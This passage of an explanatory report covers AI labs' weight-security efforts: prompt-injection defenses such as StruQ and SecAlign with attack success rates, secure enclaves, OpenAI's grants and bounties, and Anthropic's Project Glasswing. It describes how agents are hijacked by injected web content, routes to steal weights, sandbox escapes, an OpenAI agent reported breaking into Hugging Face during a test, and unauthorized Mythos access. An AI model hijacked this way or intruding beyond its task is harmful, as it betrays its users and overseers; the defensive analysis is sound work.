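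StruQ did much worse against computer-optimized attacks. An attack that used a second language model to refine its wording still worked 9 percent of the time on Llama and 36 percent on Mistral. StruQ reduced the success rate of the strongest attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, from 97 to 58 percent on Llama and from 99 to 56 percent on Mistral. This attack needs access to the model's internals to calculate how each change of wording affects the output. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes the attack harder, though an attacker may be able to prepare it on a similar open model.

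A successor to StruQ, *SecAlign* (2024), trained models to prefer the answer to the legitimate instruction over the answer to the injected one. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) credits SecAlign with cutting the success rate of even strong optimized attacks to about zero, but it breaks both StruQ and SecAlign with attacks that exploit the model's architecture. StruQ's lead author, Chen, has since worked on two more defenses, Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveToken.

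It is also unclear how much of that step OpenAI paid for. Chen and colleagues thank nine funders, including OpenAI, Google and the National Science Foundation, but don't name the grant program. OpenAI later used a related method, the instruction hierarchy, in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as a generalization of StruQ, but that doesn't show that StruQ led to it.

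Prompt injection most threatens model weights when a lab gives an AI agent access to internal files and also lets it read outside web pages. A hidden instruction on a page could then trick the agent into using that access for an attacker. A defense that works 98 percent of the time is not enough if the attacker can try a hundred pages, so the lab would still have to limit what the agent can reach.

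### Private training data

Breuer's lab worked on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs. In one version, the attacker feeds pictures to the model, collects the outputs, and trains a second network to reconstruct the pictures from the outputs. Model extraction is a different attack, which targets the model itself.

Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, tried to remove unnecessary detail before an attacker could recover it. They added layers that redraw each input using as few patterns as possible from a dictionary. Each layer chooses the values R that minimize

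½‖X − R ∗ Ω‖² + λ‖R‖₁

where X is the input, Ω is the dictionary and R records how strongly each pattern appears. The first term grows as the redrawn version loses detail, and the second grows as the layer uses more patterns. A larger λ makes the layer discard more.

On five sets of images, including faces and medical scans, the method made the attacker's reconstructions worse than other defenses did by factors of 1.1 to 18.3, depending on the measure and the test. Accuracy was comparable or higher. A factor of 1.1 is hardly an improvement. Dibbo and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to large language models. The method would not stop anyone from stealing weights, but at best it might reduce how much private data a thief could recover from them.

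### What a secure enclave protects

Mithril Security designed its system, BlindLlama, to protect users' privacy rather than model weights. It was meant to let people send questions to a model without the company running it being able to read them. BlindLlama relied on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records a fingerprint of the software a machine starts and signs the record. A user's program can check this record before it sends any data.

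BlindLlama ran Llama 2 70B, whose weights Meta had already released, but a lab can use the same idea to protect secret weights. The lab stores them encrypted, and a key server releases the key only to an enclave that proves it is running the approved program, as in the confidential computing described earlier. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares the enclave to a digital vault that opens only after this check. A thief who steals the disk gets an unreadable file. If the hardware also isolates the enclave's memory, an administrator can't read the weights while the model is running.

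A TPM alone does not provide that isolation, since it identifies software but doesn't encrypt memory. Mithril used virtual TPMs supplied by cloud companies, so users still had to trust those companies. The confidential computing built into Nvidia's H100 GPUs later made much of this workaround unnecessary. According to Mithril Security's *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, the feature arrived in the first half of 2024, and Mithril's newer software supports both methods. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that the GPU feature isn't enough by itself either, because the CPU also handles the weights and needs its own enclave.

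The performance overhead appears modest, at least for small models. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) measured less than 10 percent for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights in Intel enclaves. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would avoid having to trust a chip, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a newer enclave system, describes such methods as still too slow for large language models.

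An enclave leaves several routes to the weights open:

- The check proves that the enclave is running the approved program, but the program may have a bug that lets an attacker read the weights from inside.
- An employee who can approve new programs could approve one that copies the weights out. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* accordingly includes the environment where engineers build the enclave's software, and the procedure for loading the model, in its design principles.
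- Copies kept outside the enclave, distillation, model extraction and physical attacks on the chip all remain possible.

Few outsiders seem to have used Mithril's code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that the project had 12 stars (roughly, bookmarks by other programmers) in April 2025 and was last changed in March. These figures are weak evidence, since a lab could borrow the design without using the code, but they don't indicate that the grant changed how labs store weights.

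### From research grants to model credits

In March 2025 OpenAI widened the range of projects it wanted to fund and named five priorities: patching software, protecting private training data, detecting and responding to advanced persistent threats, connecting AI to security tools more reliably, and making AI agents resistant to attack. Confidential computing was not among them. Advanced persistent threats are intruders, often working for states, who may stay inside a network for months. The work on them is the most relevant to protecting model weights.

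OpenAI also introduced microgrants, which are API credits for building a quick prototype. A researcher may need only a few thousand queries to find out whether an idea works. OpenAI said in the same update that it was separately working with SpecterOps, a security company, on continuous simulated attacks against its own corporate, cloud and production systems. That is much closer to a test of weight security than any of the eight grants, but OpenAI did not publish how far the attackers got.

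The program changed more substantially in February 2026. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for grant seekers, reproduces a note in which OpenAI said the program would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models". In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through the program, ten times the original fund. The company wanted teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

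The first recipients were companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which combine AI models with human experts to find flaws, but it does not say how much each received. OpenAI was still inviting applications that April, and in July applicants could still use the form to request either a full research grant or credits alone. The program therefore seems to have remained open to researchers, but all the new funding OpenAI had announced for it was in credits.

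On September 3, 2026, OpenAI committed a far larger sum outside the grant program. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) pledged $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support. Daybreak, which gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work, launched in May, according to Coker's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026). OpenAI gave priority to groups with limited resources, including water utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, and wanted them to use the money within six months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time because one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July.

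The new commitment is nominally a thousand times as large as the 2023 fund, but the two sums are not comparable. The 2023 fund could pay a researcher's salary, whereas the new commitment mostly discounts a product, and OpenAI did not state the size of the discount. Fixes to open-source software might make OpenAI's weights safer if OpenAI uses that software, but fixes to a water utility's systems, though valuable, do not.

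### Are the grants worth much?

Grants can pay for defenses that no single company has enough reason to fund. A company that pays for a public tool gets only a small share of the benefit, and its competitors get the rest. Bounties don't solve this problem because they pay people to find flaws in a product. They would not have funded StruQ, which was a new way to train models. StruQ's code is public, as is the code from Mithril and the Dartmouth lab. Better supply chain tools could also help protect model weights, because RAND lists malicious code in a third-party library as one way to steal them.

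But the original awards were small. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended $330,000 over three years for Wagner's research on making AI systems resistant to attack, about nine times the hypothetical average of $36,000. OpenAI's nonprofit gave much more for other research. Grantable, drawing on the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing, lists grants of $950,000 each to UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon for work on controlling very advanced AI. Either grant would have used nearly the entire cybersecurity fund. OpenAI argues in its application form that a small, well-executed project usually achieves more than a big one "spread thin". That is reasonable for a prototype, but hardware security and long studies of real networks cost more.

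Payment in credits is a more serious limitation. Recipients can spend credits only on OpenAI's models, which works well for CoGuard's project but would not have worked for StruQ, because Chen and colleagues had to retrain models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They used open models and urged companies to make such early versions of their own models available for this research. Mithril also used an open model, and the Dartmouth lab built its own image networks. Credits might have paid for some of the scoring or programming, but not for the central experiments. As OpenAI puts more of its support into credits, it risks losing projects that could protect weights, since a researcher can't redesign the hardware a model runs on through an API.

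OpenAI has also published no evaluation of the program. Its 2024 and 2025 updates name eight of the 28 funded projects but give no award amounts or measured results. Researchers' own papers supply some of the missing information, but people whose projects failed have little reason to write about them. For a simple evaluation, OpenAI could list all 28 projects with the amount each received, what each produced, and whether anyone, including OpenAI, now uses it.

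## Project Glasswing: restricted model access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave selected organizations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Like OpenAI's newer grants, the program mostly provides model access rather than money. It helps protect model weights because AI labs run some of the software being fixed, but it also adds risk by letting more outsiders use a very capable unreleased model.

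### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

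Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Cash made up less than 4 percent of the package, although there soon turned out to be far more flaws than the available people could check and fix.

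On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries to the program, which had about 50 participants. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group includes power, water, healthcare and communications organizations, and that each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

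In August Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for open-source security. In October it reorganized access into three tiers under its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals, and moved Glasswing members into the "Specialized Access" tier. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd describes this as a merger of the two programs.

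OpenAI offers defenders similar access on a larger scale. In February 2026 it began a pilot that uses identity checks to decide who may use its models for riskier security work, with an invitation-only program for teams that need fewer restrictions. Its later program, Daybreak, has a Blue tier that offers its mainline models for common defensive work and a Red tier that gives approved organizations specialized hacking models. By September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, about ten times the number of Glasswing participants in June, though that figure includes users of the Blue tier. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge, not all of which is for model use, is also ten times Anthropic's original credit offer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that both companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

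### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Glasswing partners mostly search their own code and fix what they find. Anthropic separately scans open-source software, which it does not control, so it has to persuade someone else to make each fix. Anthropic (2026) tracks this open-source work on a public dashboard.

A Claude model reads a project's code and produces a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is a real flaw and how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists. The maintainers then write and release a patch, which users still have to install.

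Anthropic sends some reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service from October that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. Direct reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them.

Anthropic keeps the details private while maintainers work on a fix. Its deadline for going public is currently 90 days. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or until a patch appears, whichever comes first. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing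 full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes cryptographic hashes of many findings. A hash is a short string computed from a report's text. It reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

### How many flaws, and how many fixes

The dashboard's latest counts, from November 2, 2026, cover flaws that Claude models, including Mythos Preview, found in open-source software. They exclude flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own code.

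| Stage | Count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Candidates, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Disclosed | 5,087 | 1,862 reports sent after a firm's review, and 3,225 sent directly |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers responded |
| Fixed | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a patch |

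Most of the flaws that Anthropic disclosed to maintainers are not among the confirmed ones, because Anthropic reported them directly, without going through the firms. Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the disclosed flaws. Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed, but the rate for all candidates may be lower because Anthropic sends the firms those that look most serious. The confirmed count also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate was much lower for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's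 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is one of the most heavily audited software projects, so few real flaws may remain there.

Claude also seems to overrate severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that severe.

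Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, and is among the program's most persistent critics. The VulnCheck article counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats that number. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, while the 629 comes from the dashboard. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421, and suspected careless record-keeping.

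The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck's own search of the public catalog of software flaws found 442 entries, known as CVEs, that it could attribute to Anthropic. Maintainers usually publish a CVE along with a fix. Between the two autumn updates, the ledger's count of fixed flaws rose by only 15, while the dashboard's rose by 208. Even 208 is small next to the nearly 12,000 new candidates over the same period.

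VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that the fixes came in time, which was the purpose of the program.

Partners reported better results with their own code. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's follow-up to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

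Companies can fix their own code faster than volunteer maintainers can handle outside reports. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers were already struggling with many poor AI-written reports from other people.

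### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as dangerously capable. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence. It separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had put together, both of which an attacker needs. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code, while exploiting it means working out inputs that turn the mistake into a crash or a break-in.

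To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the linear trend in models' scores since early 2025. One of the benchmarks, ExploitGym, tests whether a model that is given a description of a real flaw can use it to run its own code, and covers 898 flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because they used scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

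The evidence on finding flaws was less clear because no public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted high and critical flaws published by 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had given participants up to $100 million of model use for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE said some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

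Curl was again a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, with low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. Epoch thought the practical gains were mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save human reviewers time. Garrity's later data are evidence against the improvement in severity judgments, though they cover several Claude models.

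The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, which fits Epoch AI's result for exploitation. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Delaying details is normal until flaws are fixed, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the 37,966 candidates.

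### How fixes elsewhere can protect weights

An intruder who wants a lab's weights usually has to get through a lot of software that the lab didn't write. The attack might start in an employee's browser, continue through a server's operating system and end in the cloud software that separates one program from another. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it says underpin "much of our own infrastructure". It has also promised to scan any new open-source package it adopts.

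Two of the published findings show how this could work. In one, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. The other was a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, the sealed compartments in which many cloud systems run software. The flaw let a malicious container write to files on the machine outside it. If a lab used runc, an attacker who got such a container running on the lab's servers might escape from it and look for encryption keys or weights in memory. Patches for the Linux and runc flaws block those particular routes.

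Fixes at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could protect the model's weights more directly. All three sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, and if a provider's machines hold a copy of the weights, a flaw in its service could expose them.

Such fixes also reduce the number of zero-days attackers can use. RAND expects leading states to hold several at once, and once a maintainer fixes a flaw, a state can no longer use it against an up-to-date system. The lab still has to install the patch promptly, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic counts patches but not how many routes to model weights they close, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

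### What wider access exposes

A Glasswing participant sends code and questions to a server and gets text back. If a participant's employee misuses the model or loses a password, someone may gain use of a powerful hacking tool, but not its weights. Anthropic can also end this access quickly, whereas no one can suspend a stolen copy of the weights. It did so when US export controls forced it to suspend Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access for a set of US organizations.

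A small group that communicated through a private Discord channel gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on launch day by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report.

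Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. These accounts describe unauthorized use of the model, not theft of its weights. They are still evidence of weak security at Anthropic, because a restriction is weak if it depends partly on outsiders not guessing an address. The contractor's role also shows that vetting 200 organizations is not enough if their suppliers, or Anthropic's, have looser controls.

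Access to the model can still endanger weights indirectly. An intruder could use the model to hack a lab, or train an imitation on its answers. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default so that it can monitor how customers use Mythos models. It also gives some customers access only through Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans their code and returns findings and suggested patches. These customers can't ask the model to write an attack, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this arrangement carries much less risk than direct access.

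Restricting access to a model can make its weights easier to guard. Two hundred organizations probably need far less output than millions of chatbot users, so the lab could set a lower egress limit on the servers that hold the weights. But that advantage disappears if the lab also sells the same model to the public. Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable would have Mythos too.

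## OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for security flaws

Grants and free model access mostly improve other people's software. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outsiders to find flaws in the companies' own systems, through public bug bounties on Bugcrowd and HackerOne. A bounty report can help a company fix a flaw, such as one in a website, that a thief could use as a first step toward the weights. It can't show whether the defenses closer to the weights would hold, because both companies tell researchers to stop when they reach confidential data. Anthropic also excludes attacks that use insiders, social engineering, physical break-ins or hijacked software packages, all of which a thief could use.

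### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), three months before the White House promises. It offered $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, though ordinary awards stopped at $6,500, according to TechTarget. The scope included logins, permissions, payments, plug-ins and the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023).

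In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $100,000 and added temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw. It raised rewards again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the API or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can still earn a base reward of $100,000, and bonuses for high-quality reports and loyal contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days that would have earned more under the new rates.

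The size of a reward depends on how serious OpenAI thinks the flaw is. Under its rules as of July 2024, OpenAI started from Bugcrowd's public rating list, which gives common types of flaw a default priority. It could then raise or lower that priority based on likelihood or impact, and it promised to explain any downgrade in detail. Reports in the lowest category, P5, earned nothing.

The 2024 rules excluded most problems with what a model says, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, unless they had a security impact that someone could verify directly. OpenAI argued that such problems aren't bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. The exclusion also reduces false reports. A chatbot can make up a convincing password or simulate a computer running commands, and a researcher who is fooled will report a break-in that never happened.

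ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep the code away from the rest of the system. OpenAI excluded running code there from its bounties because it is a product feature. Escaping the sandbox was eligible because an attacker who gets out may be able to reach other machines, a risk that matters for weights. To prevent false alarms, OpenAI published the system details that a researcher would see inside the sandbox and required anyone claiming an escape to submit the details they saw for comparison.

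Researchers have disagreed with OpenAI about keeping flaws secret. TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI's bounty program forbade researchers to publish the flaws they submitted, and pointed out that such terms can deny researchers credit and let a company fix flaws quietly. By July 2024, OpenAI's rules still required confidentiality until its security team gave permission to publish, but the team aimed to give it within 90 days of receiving the report.

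### How many reports, and how much money

Bugcrowd publishes a running count of rewarded reports and an average payment. Pringle reported these figures the day after launch. Later figures appeared in The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* that June, in eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* in 2025, and on the technology news site DIGIT in 2026.

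| Date | Reports rewarded since launch | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | About $786 |
| March 2025 | 209 | Not given |
| Late March 2026 | 417 | $590.95 over the previous three months |

OpenAI rewarded about as many reports in the year to March 2026 as in the program's first two years, but payments stayed small. On the first day, most were between $200 and $300, and a single $6,500 award pulled up the average, as Pringle noted. The 2026 average is less than half the first-day average, even though the maximum has risen fivefold.

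OpenAI almost certainly didn't pay a $100,000 bounty in the three months before DIGIT's report. At the past year's pace, it would have rewarded about 52 reports in that time, so a single $100,000 award would have added roughly $1,900 to the average payout.

The payments may have been small because OpenAI's public systems had few serious flaws, or because the people best able to find such flaws had better-paid work. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its medium, high and critical ranges more than fourfold on average, which suggests that it took the second explanation seriously. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, told The Record in 2023 that a low number of awards made sense given OpenAI's technology footprint.

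The counts don't show whether a flaw was near the weights or on a billing page. Even a complete list of payments would not show how much the program protects weights, because that depends on what each flaw would have let an attacker reach.

### The clause on model weights

OpenAI wrote in its July 2024 rules that "in some very limited cases" it might reward academic research on model safety, the disclosure of model weights, training data and related concerns. It asked researchers to email a paper rather than file a bug report, and it did not name an amount.

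The clause was in the part of the rules about model behavior, so OpenAI probably meant it for research on model extraction, not break-ins. Someone who found a server flaw that exposed weights would have reported it through the ordinary bounty. The offer was a weak incentive even for extraction research, because a researcher had to finish a paper without knowing whether OpenAI would pay for it.

It is unclear whether the clause still applies, because OpenAI's announcements of March 2025 and March 2026 neither repeat nor withdraw it. The clause may matter less since OpenAI opened a second bounty that covers the exposure of proprietary information, which could easily include weights.

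### The Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) launched this second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on March 25. It covers abuse and safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws, mainly those involving AI agents, proprietary information, and controls on accounts.

An agent is a model that acts for a user, for instance by browsing websites or sending email. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that take over someone's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's private information. The attack has to work at least half the time, which makes reports easy to reproduce but excludes some attacks that are still dangerous. For example, an attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, but a criminal could plant it on a web page that thousands of agents visit.

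The program also accepts reports of agents taking harmful actions without a prompt injection, if the harm is plausible and material. Researchers may test connections made through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data), but they must obey the terms of any other company involved.

The proprietary information category includes answers that reveal confidential information related to the model's reasoning. Such material could help a rival train its own model. The category also includes flaws that expose other proprietary information, but OpenAI doesn't specify what kinds.

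OpenAI pays for reports of ways to get around its limits on automated use, manipulate the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust, or evade a ban. These account controls may help prevent copying because they make it harder for a rival to distill a model, but they don't protect the original weights from theft.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program pays up to $7,500 for a severe problem that a researcher can reproduce consistently and explain how to fix. OpenAI had paid an average of $500 for two reports within a few days of the launch, according to DIGIT. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them.

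Staff from OpenAI's security and safety bounties sort incoming reports and can move a report from one program to the other. The main test is whether a problem gives users features or data beyond their authorized access. If it does, OpenAI sends it to the security bounty. For example, a report belongs in the security program if a broken permission check let a researcher open a confidential OpenAI document. It probably belongs in the safety program if a model revealed the document's contents in an answer and nobody got past an access check. The choice can greatly affect the researcher's reward, because the safety program's maximum is a small fraction of the security program's.

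### Anthropic's move to a public bounty

Anthropic took longer to offer bounties to the public. Until May 2026, it had only the unpaid disclosure policy and the private bounties described earlier. The policy covered all internet-facing systems that Anthropic owned or controlled, but not service providers' systems, even those under an Anthropic web address. That was a substantial gap for weights, since other companies' clouds also serve Anthropic's models. A researcher who found a flaw in one of those clouds had to follow that company's rules instead.

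Anthropic closed the policy to new reports on May 7 and sent researchers to its new public bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). Most people can now try for a reward without an invitation, though Anthropic excludes anyone on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions.

Anthropic divides its products and systems into core and non-core, and presumably pays less for flaws in the non-core ones. Products in beta or research preview count as non-core for their first month. OpenAI, by contrast, offers special bonuses for testing newly launched features. Anthropic's approach avoids paying top rates for flaws it might soon have found itself, but it gives researchers less reason to look at new code, which has had the least testing.

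Flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated scripts that build and test code, are also non-core unless a researcher shows that they affect a core system. This exception is important because an attacker could use such a flaw to slip malicious code into a company's software.

Anthropic sometimes chooses to pay a flat $100 when a report only leads it to update its documentation, or when another company makes the fix and Anthropic coordinates it. That seems low for the second case, because a flaw in a supplier's software could be very useful to someone trying to steal weights.

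Anthropic requires a working demonstration, called a proof of concept, and pays only once for flaws with the same underlying cause. As in OpenAI's program, jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers go through a separate channel. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

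Anthropic also excludes widely publicized zero-days that have no patch, or whose patch has been out for less than 30 days. Under a separate rule, it considers public zero-days case by case if the patch is less than seven days old, so it isn't entirely clear how it treats reports in the first week. A waiting period makes sense because hundreds of people might otherwise report the same flaw within hours. But attackers also have the best chance of finding an unpatched server in those first weeks, when Anthropic has to find such servers itself.

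### Four routes that Anthropic's bounty leaves out

Anthropic lists 12 types of finding that normally earn no reward. Most, such as missing security settings on cookies, would be of little use to someone trying to steal model weights, but four are serious routes to stealing them.

Anthropic's bounty excludes "compromises involving an insider". An engineer with access to the weights may not need a software flaw to steal them, and could copy the file or approve someone else's request to copy it. The companies promised the White House they would guard against this threat. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because without it an employee could plant a flaw, tell a friend where to find it and split the reward.

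Social engineering means tricking people rather than machines. An attacker might phone an employee while posing as technical support, or send a link to a fake login page, and then use the stolen login to try to reach the model weights. Anthropic pays no bounties for social engineering and forbids researchers to try it on any employee, contractor or representative.

Physical intrusion includes entering a data center to steal a drive or attach a device to a machine. An alarm or guard may stop the intruder, but a researcher working remotely for a bounty can't test either one.

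In dependency hijacking, an attacker takes control of a software package that a company uses, or causes the company's tools to install a malicious package in its place. The company then runs the attacker's code on its own machines, perhaps including those that handle weights. A realistic test could harm other companies that install the same public package. Anthropic's promise to scan new open-source packages before adopting them addresses part of this risk, but a later update could make a scanned package malicious.

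OpenAI's 2023 rules had some of the same gaps. TechTarget reported that they excluded social engineering and attacks using stolen or leaked credentials. Real attackers don't follow these limits. SecurityWeek reported that intruders compromised two employees' devices and stole credential material from OpenAI's code repositories. This was not a theft of weights, but attackers often use stolen credentials to gain further access.

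### Why companies hire testers for these routes

A company can let strangers test its website because it owns the website and can repair it, but it can't give that permission on behalf of its employees. Someone who offers an engineer money for the weights puts that engineer under real pressure, and if the engineer accepts, no patch can undo the result. A guard could hurt a researcher who breaks in, and the break-in might also affect other companies in the building.

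An open invitation would also give real thieves an excuse. A spy caught bribing an employee could claim to be a bounty hunter who was about to file a report. The company would have trouble disproving this, since an honest tester would have done the same things up to that point.

The number of researchers is also a problem. More than 4,500 had signed up for OpenAI's bounty by mid-June 2023, according to The Record. If even a tenth of them had sent fake login pages to OpenAI's staff, employees would have faced hundreds of practice attacks and might have started ignoring warnings about real ones. OpenAI said in March 2025 that real attackers had recently targeted its employees with a phishing campaign.

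A contract with a small team of testers solves much of this. The company knows who they are, agrees with them on dates and methods, and can stop the test at any time. The testers can phish a chosen group of employees, or try to enter an office carrying a letter that explains who hired them.

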